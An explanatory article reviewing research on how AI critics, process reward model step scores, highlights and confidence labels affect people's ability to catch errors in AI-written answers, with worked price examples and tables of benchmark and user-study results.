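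Scientists have been impressed by how much material newer critics read. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 expert scientists assess reviews that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 and Claude 4.5 wrote of papers from Nature-family journals. Several experts praised the AI reviewers for inspecting a paper's code, which human reviewers often skip. One expert wrote of a reported bug, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". This thoroughness is an advantage over a tired or busy reader, but it makes the critique harder to verify. One expert used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check a GPT-5.2 comment, and so relied on one AI system to judge another.

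In everyday software work, developers reject most suggestions from AI reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyses 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from human reviewers. That is also far below the 89% of issues that developers kept in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, but keeping a comment in a review takes less effort than changing a program. A rejected suggestion isn't necessarily wrong, but the data suggest that programmers who are responsible for the result are selective.

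Newer AI critics still miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 planted errors in code and analysis, then it and models from other companies reviewed the work. Their combined reviews identified only 56.7% of the planted errors, according to an automated comparison. A reader who assumed that unmarked passages were correct would have missed many of the rest. The test had no human readers, so it didn't measure how many errors people would have found on their own.

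Critiques may also get people to think harder without necessarily making them more accurate. In *It makes you think* (2025), 24 knowledge workers used AI to draw up shortlists. Some also saw "provocations", short AI-written texts that criticized the AI's suggestions and offered alternatives. The provocations prompted critical thinking, but the researchers left measuring their effect to future work.

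### Why more flaws found can mean worse judgments

The number of flaws a critic finds is weak evidence of whether an answer is right. A critic could validly complain that a correct bicycle price of 220.32 has no currency sign, that it doesn't mention rounding, and that the steps could be clearer. A customer who read these complaints might trust the price less. In the 2022 summary experiment, critiques lowered the ratings, but there was no correct rating to compare them with, so the drop could reflect better judgment, harsher judgment or both.

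The share of answers that are wrong also matters. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong prices and 20% of right ones, and a customer rejects every price it flags. The table shows how many of 100 prices the customer judges correctly.

| Solver's accuracy | Accept every price | Reject every flagged price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 80 |
| 90% | 90 | 80 |

The critic helps a lot in a test where half the prices are wrong. But when the solver is right 90% of the time, the same critic leads the customer to catch eight wrong prices and reject 18 right ones, so the customer would do better to ignore it. This problem doesn't show up in experiments that plant an error in every item. The customer can still benefit if they can tell good comments from bad ones. CriticGPT's contractors often could, and they deleted its false claims.

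OpenAI also tested judgment more directly by giving contractors from the CriticGPT pool 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. They couldn't run the code, but they could read a model's critique of each solution. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices, although the same kind of contractor wrote fuller critiques with a model's help in another experiment. This was an early critic without the search for better critiques, and the researchers think it had too little computing power to find bugs in solutions that had taken many attempts to produce. A current critic might do better.

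### Readers without fifty minutes

Ordinary users usually have less time and knowledge than the contractors in the CriticGPT study. The most relevant evidence comes from two studies of people without specialist knowledge, although neither tested critiques like CriticGPT's.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, to 192 people recruited online. Participants questioned an OpenAI chatbot before choosing between two answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%. The arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

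In the second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, and half also received its list of points to check, such as the exact translation of a disputed word. The list is close to a critique that tells the reader where to look. Experts confirmed that for every wrong answer, at least one suggested check was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction. Yet the group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

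A more recent study had better results with debate, in which models argue for opposing answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers five experiments with 507 people in total, on questions about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%. On related subtopics, accuracy went from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value was 1.0, so there is no statistical support for a gain. Judges were still wrong about two times in five after the debates. Debate also gives readers a case for each side, while a critique usually gives only the case against an answer.

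A critique is most likely to help ordinary users when they can check it immediately. The bicycle customer can confirm the comment on step 3 in a few seconds. A warning about a file path may be just as accurate, but a user who can't read code has to trust either the solver or the critic. Asking for the user's own view first, as Tufano and colleagues suggest for developers, would help only if the user knows enough to have one. Otherwise, it would be more useful to give them something to test, such as a file name that gets past the check when it shouldn't.

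## How are step scores computed, and how often are they wrong?

Unlike a critic's comment, a step score is only a number and doesn't give the user a claim to check. To use the 0.12 beside step 3 of the bicycle problem, the customer would need to know what probability it represents and how often such scores are wrong.

### How a PRM produces a score

For a problem x and a trace with steps s₁, s₂ and so on, the score of step t is the PRM's estimate of

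p_t = P(step t is correct | x, s₁, …, s_t)

A PRM is usually a language model with extra training. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which a marker follows each step. At each marker, the PRM computes how likely "Yes" and "No" are as the next word. The score is the share of their combined probability that goes to "Yes", so a 12% share gives a score of 0.12. Each score depends only on the text before the marker, so the score for the tax in step 3 doesn't take into account the total in step 4.

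Training requires traces in which the first error is already known. To place the first error at step j, a PRM has to pass every earlier step and fail step j. Gadetsky and colleagues write the probability of this as

P(first error at step j) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_{j−1} × (1 − p_j)

With the invented bicycle scores, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.88, or 0.84. The probability that there is no error is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.12 × 0.09, or 0.01. Training adjusts the PRM to maximize the average log probability of the true position across many traces. When the first error is at step 3, the formula does not include step 4's score, so this trace provides no training signal for scoring step 4.

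### Human labels and sampled continuations

The labels can come from people, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), whose dataset, PRM800K, developers still use. Human labelers judge whether each step is right, which is what a reader wants to know, but their work takes a lot of time. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert work to label 1,860 steps for *Hard2Verify*, a test built from competition mathematics.

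A cheaper method asks how often a model can still reach the right answer from a given step. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, describe how it works:

1. A model, called the completer, receives the problem and the steps so far.
2. It finishes the solution several times.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known one and counts the successes.

Suppose 14 of 16 continuations from step 2 of the bicycle problem end in 220.32. The label for step 2 is 14/16, or 0.875. From step 3, most continuations carry the wrong tax forward, but three notice the mistake and correct it, so the label is 3/16, or 0.19. With K successes in N continuations, and q = K/N, training minimizes

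L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when the score p equals q. Some developers instead turn the count into a yes-or-no label. Under the rule Ding and colleagues describe, a step counts as correct if even one continuation succeeds, so the wrong tax in step 3 would get a "correct" label.

Ding and colleagues compared such labels from four completers with human labels on 3,400 solutions. The completers' labels sometimes placed the error too early because a weak completer failed after a correct step, or too late because a strong one repaired a real error. Even on problems that the completers usually solved, their labels tended to place the error too late.

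Chance adds more noise to the labels. Li and colleagues trained on about 3.2 million steps with 16 continuations each. If a step's true chance of success is 50%, between 5 and 11 of its 16 continuations will succeed about nine times in ten, so the same step could get a label of 0.31 or 0.69.

### Why a success estimate can mislead a reader

A PRM trained on continuations estimates whether the solver will eventually succeed. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes a similar score as the "expected final outcome after continuation, not intrinsic prefix quality". Such a PRM can therefore score a correct step low because the hard part is still to come, or a wrong step high because the solver will probably fix it.

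In an example from Nikulkov, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 where 8 belongs. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the later numbers match the real sequence. The list is still wrong, but a reader who looked only at the last few scores would see them rising.

The estimate also depends on which model will finish the solution. Suppose a strong model succeeds from a given step 90% of the time, but the user's weaker model succeeds only 60% of the time. A PRM that learned perfectly from the strong model would score the step 0.9, which is 0.3 too high for this user. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, tested this kind of mismatch by having a weaker model continue the solutions. The PRM's scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems.

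*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also reports that PRMs often overestimate success. This matters less when a program uses the scores to choose between solutions, because only their order counts. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that scores can be in the right order and still be wrong as probabilities. For example, halving every score would leave the best solution on top. But a reader who takes 0.8 to mean "80% likely to be right" needs the number to be accurate.

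### What counts as correct after the first error?

Developers need a rule for steps like the bicycle's step 4, which only carry an earlier error forward. Pandit and colleagues told their experts to mark such steps as incorrect, while Gadetsky and colleagues avoid the question by training only up to the first error.

A display that follows the experts' rule would show two red marks for the single mistake in the bicycle example, so the number of marks is a poor guide to the number of mistakes.

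Reasoning models also often try an idea, see that it fails and go back. A PRM that reads only the steps so far may flag an idea that the solver is about to reject. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found that a PRM without access to later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, pointed to the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. Letting it read the later steps cut the share of wrong locations to 15.7%. That is a good reason to wait until the trace is finished before marking it, since flags that appear while the solver is still writing can't draw on later steps.

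### How a score becomes a flag

Developers choose the threshold, the score below which a step is flagged, in several ways. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and treats the first step below it as the error. Others choose the threshold that works best on a test. For some of the PRMs they compared, Jia and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest combined score on a set of maths problems.

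A threshold that works well in a test may flag too many steps for ordinary users, because the combined score weights accuracy on flawed and sound traces equally. When a user's solver is usually right, a lower threshold would avoid many false alarms but miss some errors.

A threshold is also easier to interpret if the scores are *calibrated*, which means, for example, that about 80% of the steps scored 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured the average gap between scores and correctness for a model built by their own company, FuturixAI. The gap was 7.3 percentage points, and it fell to 1.1 after they adjusted the scores with a two-parameter curve fitted to 100 labelled solutions. When they read the probabilities directly from the underlying language model, the gap was 21.1 points before the adjustment and 1.5 after it.

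Developers can easily fix poor calibration, but calibration alone doesn't make a checker useful. If 95% of steps are correct, a checker that prints 0.95 beside every step is perfectly calibrated and never finds an error.

Calibration on one kind of problem may not carry over to another. Agnihotri and Kapoor also had their model estimate whether whole answers were right, and calibrated those estimates on maths problems of mixed difficulty. On harder problems, the average estimate was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were right. Before calibration, the model also gave some programming answers more than a 90% chance of being right, but only 74% of those were. A developer would need labelled examples of the questions users ask to calibrate the estimates for them.

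### BetaPRM lowers scores it is unsure of

A score of 0.6 could mean that the PRM has good grounds for 0.6, or that it has little idea. Li and colleagues built BetaPRM to tell these apart. For each step it predicts a success probability, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is high when the model is confident in μ. The uncertainty of the score is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) )

and the adjusted score is

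s = μ − λσ

where λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. The researchers used λ = 0.5 when they tested error detection. Here are two steps with the same μ and invented values of κ:

| μ | κ | σ | Adjusted score | Flag at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 23 | 0.10 | 0.55 | No |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.48 | Yes |

BetaPRM learns κ from the counts of successful continuations. When a prediction doesn't fit the count, the training penalty is larger if the confidence was high, so BetaPRM learns to assign high confidence only where its predictions tend to match the counts.

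The adjustment barely changed error detection. Li and colleagues trained BetaPRM and a standard PRM on each of four base models, then tested them on maths and science problems with images. BetaPRM's overall F1 score was higher on two base models, lower on one and equal on one, and never differed by more than 1.2 points. It helped more with choosing the best of 16 solutions, raising accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average.

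The adjusted score is also harder for a reader to interpret, because 0.48 is no longer the estimated chance of anything. Showing "0.60, low confidence" would be clearer. Qiao and colleagues point out that BetaPRM does not correct for a solver weaker than the completer, which can still make its scores too high.

### How often do checkers find the first error?

*ProcessBench*, a widely used test, has 3,400 solutions to maths problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. People marked the first error in each solution or recorded that there was none. A checker has to name the exact step, or say that the solution is sound. Its F1 score is again the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, a, and on sound ones, b:

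F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

This differs from the usual F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. A checker can score well on this version even if most of the flags users see are false.

The results below are percentages reported by Zhang and colleagues, whose own checker is GPRM. Of the test's four sets, GSM8K (school word problems) is the easiest and Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) is the hardest.

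| Checker | GSM8K, flawed | GSM8K, sound | Omni-MATH, flawed | Omni-MATH, sound | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B, PRM with continuation labels | 32.4 | 91.7 | 14.2 | 73.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, PRM with human labels | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.1 | 56.5 |
| GPRM-14B, PRM that reads the whole trace | 62.3 | 93.4 | 72.5 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini, general model with a prompt | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |

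All four were better at accepting correct solutions than at finding errors. The PRM trained with human labels did much better than the one trained with continuation labels, although the two also differ in other ways. GPRM is the newest of the four, but it did worse than o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model with no special training for this task. A small PRM takes less compute to run on every step, but a good general model may check them more accurately.

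ProcessBench is now too easy to show how well checkers judge the work of strong solvers. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the best PRMs on ProcessBench, had an F1 of 78.3 on that test but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify.

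| Checker | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught | First error located in flawed solutions | Sound solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 62.7% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 25.9% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 28.1% | 55.6% |

The general models were prompted to judge every step for the first two columns, and to find only the first error for the last two. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely flagged a correct step, but it passed more than half of the wrong ones. The weakest checkers passed almost everything, so a user would have learned very little from the absence of flags on a trace.

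These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones can catch more errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution and flagged a step if any run marked it wrong. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but extra runs can only add flags, so false alarms build up too. Having the model rewrite each proof as short, self-contained parts and check each part separately produced 28% fewer false flags per proof than having it judge the original.

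These tests compare checkers with expert labels and did not involve readers. They are almost entirely on mathematics, where people can usually agree on what an error is. A user asking about a contract or a medical symptom has no reason to expect the same accuracy.

### How many flags are false alarms?

Even a low false-alarm rate per step can make a false flag likely somewhere in a long trace. If each of ten correct steps has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For 50 correct steps, it is about 92%.

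Suppose a solver writes 1,000 traces of ten steps each, and 200 of the traces contain exactly one wrong step. If we count later steps that depend on the error as correct, there are 200 wrong steps and 9,800 correct ones. A checker that catches 80% of the wrong steps and falsely flags 5% of the correct ones produces 160 true flags and 490 false ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are right.

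| False-alarm rate per correct step | Sound traces with a false flag | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 1% | 10% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 160 | 49 | 77% |

The table assumes that the checker still catches 80% of errors as its false alarms fall. Lowering the threshold on a given PRM would reduce both the errors caught and the false alarms, so reaching the lower rows would probably take a better checker. The second column also assumes that false alarms are independent, so a false flag on one step doesn't make another more likely.

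GPT-5's false alarms on Hard2Verify were not independent. It flagged 5.6% of correct steps and caught 78.7% of wrong ones, close to the rates in the first row. The solutions averaged 9.3 steps, so independent false alarms would have put at least one flag on about 42% of the fully correct solutions. Only 14.3% of them were flagged when GPT-5 judged every step. One likely reason is that its instructions counted any step based on an error as wrong, so a single mistaken objection could lead to several false flags in the same solution.

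A flag anywhere in a trace is therefore more informative than the step-by-step arithmetic suggests. GPT-5 flagged at least one step in 93.7% of the flawed solutions. If the same rates held for the 1,000 traces above, it would flag 187 of the 200 flawed traces and 114 of the 800 sound ones. About 62% of the flagged traces would contain an error, although not always at the flagged step. An interface could therefore show "this solution may contain an error" with more justification than "this step is wrong".

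As with written critiques, the accuracy of step checks also depends on how often the solver makes mistakes. With a single run of their method on GPT-5.5, Barkallah and colleagues found 66% of the errors that mathematicians had identified in AI-written research proofs, and 77% of the model's objections matched a real error. But 13 of the 16 proofs were flawed, so there were many errors to find.

If only 20 of the 1,000 traces above contained an error, the checker with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce 16 true flags and 499 false ones, so 3% of its flags would be right. At GPT-5's rates for whole solutions, about 12% of the flagged traces would contain an error.

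## Do scores and highlights on steps help readers?

No published controlled experiment seems to have tested ordinary users reading a reasoning trace with and without PRM scores. Researchers do use such displays. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) plots the score of each step over shaded bands for correct and incorrect steps, with a dashed line where the error occurs. But the bicycle customer, unlike readers of those plots, doesn't know what a score means or where the error is.

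The nearest evidence comes from studies of uncertainty scores, highlights and confidence labels. Few of these marks come from a separate checker.

### Scores on each step reduced outside checking

The closest experiment is in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). In it, 192 US adults recruited through Prolific answered eight yes-or-no questions about medicines and illnesses. Nearly all had a university degree, and none had a medical job. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, had already answered each question in a paragraph or two with links to sources, and half of its answers were wrong. Participants could open the links or search Google in a panel on the same screen.

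In one wrong answer, the model wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved spironolactone for acne. Doctors do prescribe it for acne, but off-label, meaning without that approval. The model's source list included an item called "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", so readers could find a reason to doubt the claim just by glancing at the links.

Each participant saw one of four displays, with 48 people per display. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. For the step-level display, the model split its answer into a central claim and several arguments, labelled each argument as supporting or attacking the claim, and estimated its uncertainty about each one. Participants saw the result as an interactive graph of connected boxes. In the word-level display, a darker red background meant the model had given that word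 a lower probability when it wrote it.

| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct overall | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed people's accuracy. People were using some judgment of their own, because they scored above the 50% they would have got by agreeing with every answer.

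Participants who saw step scores checked less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also more often said that they had based their answer on the AI's (74.3% against 67.5%). The other two displays did not significantly reduce clicks or searches. Clicks and searches were logged, which is stronger evidence than asking people whether they would verify something, as Lim and colleagues did.

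People with step scores clicked fewer links, but they accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers as people without scores. That may be because clicking didn't help much. Some of the links were broken, and one participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got only half the questions right. The groups were also too small to rule out a difference of a few points.

In the search logs, people with step scores searched on 33.9% of the questions that the AI got wrong but only 15.7% of those it got right. In the group without scores, the two rates didn't differ significantly. So people with scores probably didn't need some of the searches they skipped.

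### The graph may matter more than the numbers

Villavicencio and colleagues didn't include a group that saw the graph without the percentages, so their results can't show whether the graph or the percentages reduced outside checking. The graph also listed arguments against the answer, and readers who have seen both sides may feel less need to look elsewhere.

Layout alone can help readers. *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) turned reasoning traces into two kinds of interactive visualization. Readers understood the reasoning more accurately with either one than with the raw text, and found it took less effort. The graph that Zhou and colleagues tested also helped students locate errors without a checker.

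The scores in the medical study also came from the solver itself. In the bicycle example, the solver would rate its own confidence that the tax applies to 240, and it may well give a high rating even if it has misread the problem. A PRM at least makes a separate judgment, and people might respond differently if they knew that.

The conditions also made checking unusually easy, since ordinary users don't have a search panel next to every answer. Many participants said they checked because they already knew AI makes mistakes. The drop would probably be smaller for people who rarely check in everyday use, because they have less checking to give up.

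### Red words made people agree more

The word-level display raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Acceptance rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so accuracy didn't improve.

A word's probability is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Once the solver has written "0.08 × 240 =", the number 19.20 is nearly certain to come next, so it would have little or no shading. Only 240 could plausibly have been a different number, and if the solver misread the problem but gave 240 a high probability, that would be unshaded too. The customer would then see no shading and might assume the line was correct. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that word-level marks reassure people. Some of their participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

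Other studies of marks on parts of an answer have had different results. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which highlighting uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. They cite another in which programmers finished faster when an interface highlighted the code they were most likely to need to edit. The information behind the marks could explain some of the difference, since it is more useful for a programmer to know which code will probably need changing than where the model might have chosen another word.

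### Highlights saved time but hid errors

The highlights in *HoT* show which facts from the question the solver used. They don't indicate whether a step is correct, but readers seem to have treated them as if they did.

In the *HoT* experiment, 63 undergraduate and graduate students each judged ten answers to school maths problems and reading-comprehension questions. The answers came from a pool in which half were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights and others saw the same answers without them, so this comparison isolates the effect of the highlights better than the medical study does. Students had up to two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

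| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

Students were about a quarter faster with highlights, but they missed many more wrong answers. Each group had roughly 30 people, and individuals differed widely, so the gain on right answers could easily be chance, though the increase in missed wrong answers is harder to attribute to chance.

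Part of that loss may come from a scoring rule. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the student as having judged the answer "incorrect". Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, and they got credit whenever this happened on a wrong answer. The same rule would have lowered their score on right answers.

One of the wrong answers that students accepted shows how highlights can mislead. A music festival costs ¥420, Arash has ¥90, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The solver correctly calculated the club's share as ¥84 but then subtracted only Arash's ¥90, so it gave the amount he still needed as ¥330 instead of ¥246. The highlighted facts were all correct, and the missing subtraction couldn't be highlighted because it wasn't on the screen. In another case, a football passage mentioned three field goals by the same kicker.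 The solver missed one, left it unhighlighted and answered "two".

The *HoT* researchers argue that highlights would still help overall, because models are usually right. If m is the share of a solver's answers that are right, a reader's expected accuracy, in percent, is

with highlights: 84.5m + 54.8(1 − m)

without highlights: 78.8m + 72.2(1 − m)

Highlights raise the reader's accuracy only if the solver is right more than about 75% of the time. If the solver is right 90% of the time, readers would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without them, but a reader who accepted every answer would score 90%. Readers check answers to catch the wrong ones, and students accepted 45% of wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without.

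The students' task was also narrower than most everyday use. They had to judge each answer from the text alone, so the study can't show whether highlights make people less likely to look something up.

### Arbitrary confidence labels influenced people as much as the truth did

The October 2026 study by Warren and colleagues has the broadest sample. Each of its 5,151 participants spent at least 30 seconds on one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of a blood-pressure drug doctors recommend. In the wrong version of the physics answer, for instance, the chatbot multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and got 8 metres per second squared instead of 2.

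The researchers attached high or low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. That makes it possible to see what a label does when it carries no information. People rated accuracy on a five-point scale, and these are the averages for everyone who saw some kind of confidence mark:

| | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |
| Answer was right | 3.77 |
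| Answer was wrong | 3.62 |

An arbitrary label changed people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right did. Both effects were small, but people could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones themselves, so a label could have informed or misled them, depending on how reliable it was. The label had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, so people didn't seem to notice when it was mistaken.

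The type of mark mattered less. It had a slight overall effect on accuracy ratings, but no two types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. People who saw source icons with a sentence about confidence were the most satisfied with the information they had for judging the answer, averaging 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for those who saw a prominent confidence bubble.

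This study measured first impressions rather than reliance. Participants couldn't open a source or ask a follow-up question, and they didn't have to act on the answer. The marks applied to the whole answer, so they couldn't help anyone locate an error. One 17-year-old interviewee asked for something closer to a step check, with the chatbot putting its less certain parts in bold and asking users to fact-check them.

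### Adding a reason to the score

With only a low score, the bicycle customer knows that step 3 is doubtful, but not that the problem is the price being taxed. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding that kind of detail to an interface.

Their system, U-Lens, first uses a small statistical model to estimate how likely a piece of text is to be factually supported. The model relies on signals from the solver's writing process, such as word probabilities. The researchers trained this model on 7,059 pieces of text that another AI model had labelled with the help of web searches. U-Lens then lists the most doubtful words, sentences and passages in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. A separate step looks for parts of the text that seem to conflict.

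The comparison interface used the same statistical model but showed only a label of low, medium or high support for each sentence. This is fairly close to showing bare step scores, although the text was biographies and explanations of historical events and scientific topics, not reasoning traces.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 26, all regular users of AI models, tried both interfaces. They imagined preparing background material for a group assignment. For each text, they could check exactly five items before handing it to a teammate.

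| | Support labels only | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on text without an error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Checked items judged correctly | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the handover note, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 |

People spent about a third of their checks on error-free text when they had labels alone, but almost none when they had U-Lens. The ten-point difference in correct judgments was not statistically significant. Even with U-Lens, people misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked, nearly all of which contained a real error. So leading readers to an error isn't always enough for them to recognize it.

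One participant explained the problem with a label that comes without an explanation: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" Ten of the 18 participants said that U-Lens helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page. Participants chose its main recommended action in 43 of 90 checks, so they didn't simply follow its advice.

U-Lens also narrowed what people read. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence", though another spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked text. Mei and colleagues counted wasted checks but not the errors that people left in the text, so their results can't show how many errors people missed because of this narrowing. They also excluded texts that were nearly flawless or full of errors. In a mostly correct text, more of the marks would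 be false alarms.

The participants were young and familiar with AI models. The study required them to check something, whereas an ordinary user can ignore the list. U-Lens may therefore be better evidence of how people check than of whether they would choose to.

### Why might a step score replace outside checking?

Step scores may save effort by showing people which answers they can safely leave unchecked. This fits the search logs from the medical study, where people with step scores searched less when the AI was right. But they didn't finish significantly sooner, perhaps because they spent the saved time reading the graph.

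Readers may also take the scores to mean that an answer has already been checked, which is how one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees treated high confidence. Twelve people with step scores said they hadn't verified answers, compared with five who saw a score for the whole answer and four who saw shaded words. Some of those who didn't verify said they trusted the AI, and others said it had already summarized the key information.

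With step scores, people checked less, but they did not agree with the AI more often. Their confidence in their own answers fell from 4.25 to 3.96, and their confidence in the AI's answers did not change significantly. This suggests that they did not take the scores for a finished check, which should have made them surer of their answers or more likely to agree with the AI.

That combination could also mean that the scores gave people nothing to act on. A customer who sees "88% uncertain" beside the tax has a reason to worry but may not know what to look up. The U-Lens results partly support this explanation, because people chose their checks much better when a doubtful passage came with a reason and a suggested next step. But the interface added the reasons, the ranking and the suggestions together, so any of them could have made the difference. And because everyone had to make five checks,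 the study couldn't show whether people who see only scores give up on checking.

The data show that a label with reasons and priorities is a better guide to what to check than a bare label. It remains unclear whether people in the medical study skipped outside checks because they no longer needed them or because the display looked like a check. Either would reduce clicks, and the questions were so hard that extra checking might not have improved accuracy.

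A better test would show readers the same trace in the same layout with real PRM scores, scores shuffled between steps, or no scores, and let them open sources in every version. If shuffled scores reduced checking as much as real ones, the appearance of a check would be enough to make people check less. If only real scores reduced checking, and mainly on correct steps, they would be saving readers effort. A fourth version could add a one-line reason to each low score, such as "the tax may apply to the sale price", to test whether people check more when they know what to look for.

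## What do calculators, code execution and proof checkers add?

The calculator passed the wrong tax on the bicycle because it checked only the arithmetic. Program runs and proof checkers have a similar limit. All three reliably answer a narrow question, but a person or a model has to write that question.

| Check | What a pass establishes | A pass on the bicycle's wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The two sides are equal | 0.08 × 240 is 19.20 |
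| Program run | This code gives this output for this input | For $240 and 15% off, the code returns 223.20 |
| Proof checker | A formal conclusion follows from formal assumptions | If the tax is 8% of 240, the tax is 19.20 |

All three passes are correct, but none shows that the problem was translated correctly or that taxing $240 was right.

A checker also needs a third result besides pass and fail. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arithmetic checker that evaluates only claims made entirely of numbers. It passes 3 + 4 = 7 and refutes 1² + 2² = 7. It returns "inconclusive" for any claim that contains a variable or words. The claim the customer most needs to check, "The tax applies to the list price", would therefore come back inconclusive.

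### A program run depends on the input

Suppose the solver writes its method as a short program that takes off the discount and then mistakenly adds 8% of the list price. Running the program exposes the mistake for some discounts the user might try, but not for others.

| Discount | Solver's program | Correct price |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 259.20 | 259.20 |
| 15% | 223.20 | 220.32 |
| 100% | 19.20 | 0.00 |

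The wrong program gives the right price when there is no discount and a plausible one at 15% off. At 100% off, it charges $19.20 in tax on a free bicycle, so a customer could see that something is wrong without knowing the correct total for any other case.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether people judge AI-written code better when they can see more of what it does. *Live programming* displays a program's intermediate values beside each line and updates them as the user edits. Eight participants had live programming. The other nine had to press a button to run the code and add their own commands to print any values they wanted. Fifteen of the 17 were students and two were professional engineers.

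Each person had ten minutes for each of two tasks and could choose from five AI suggestions per task. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, taking the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the suggestions for this task was fully correct. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

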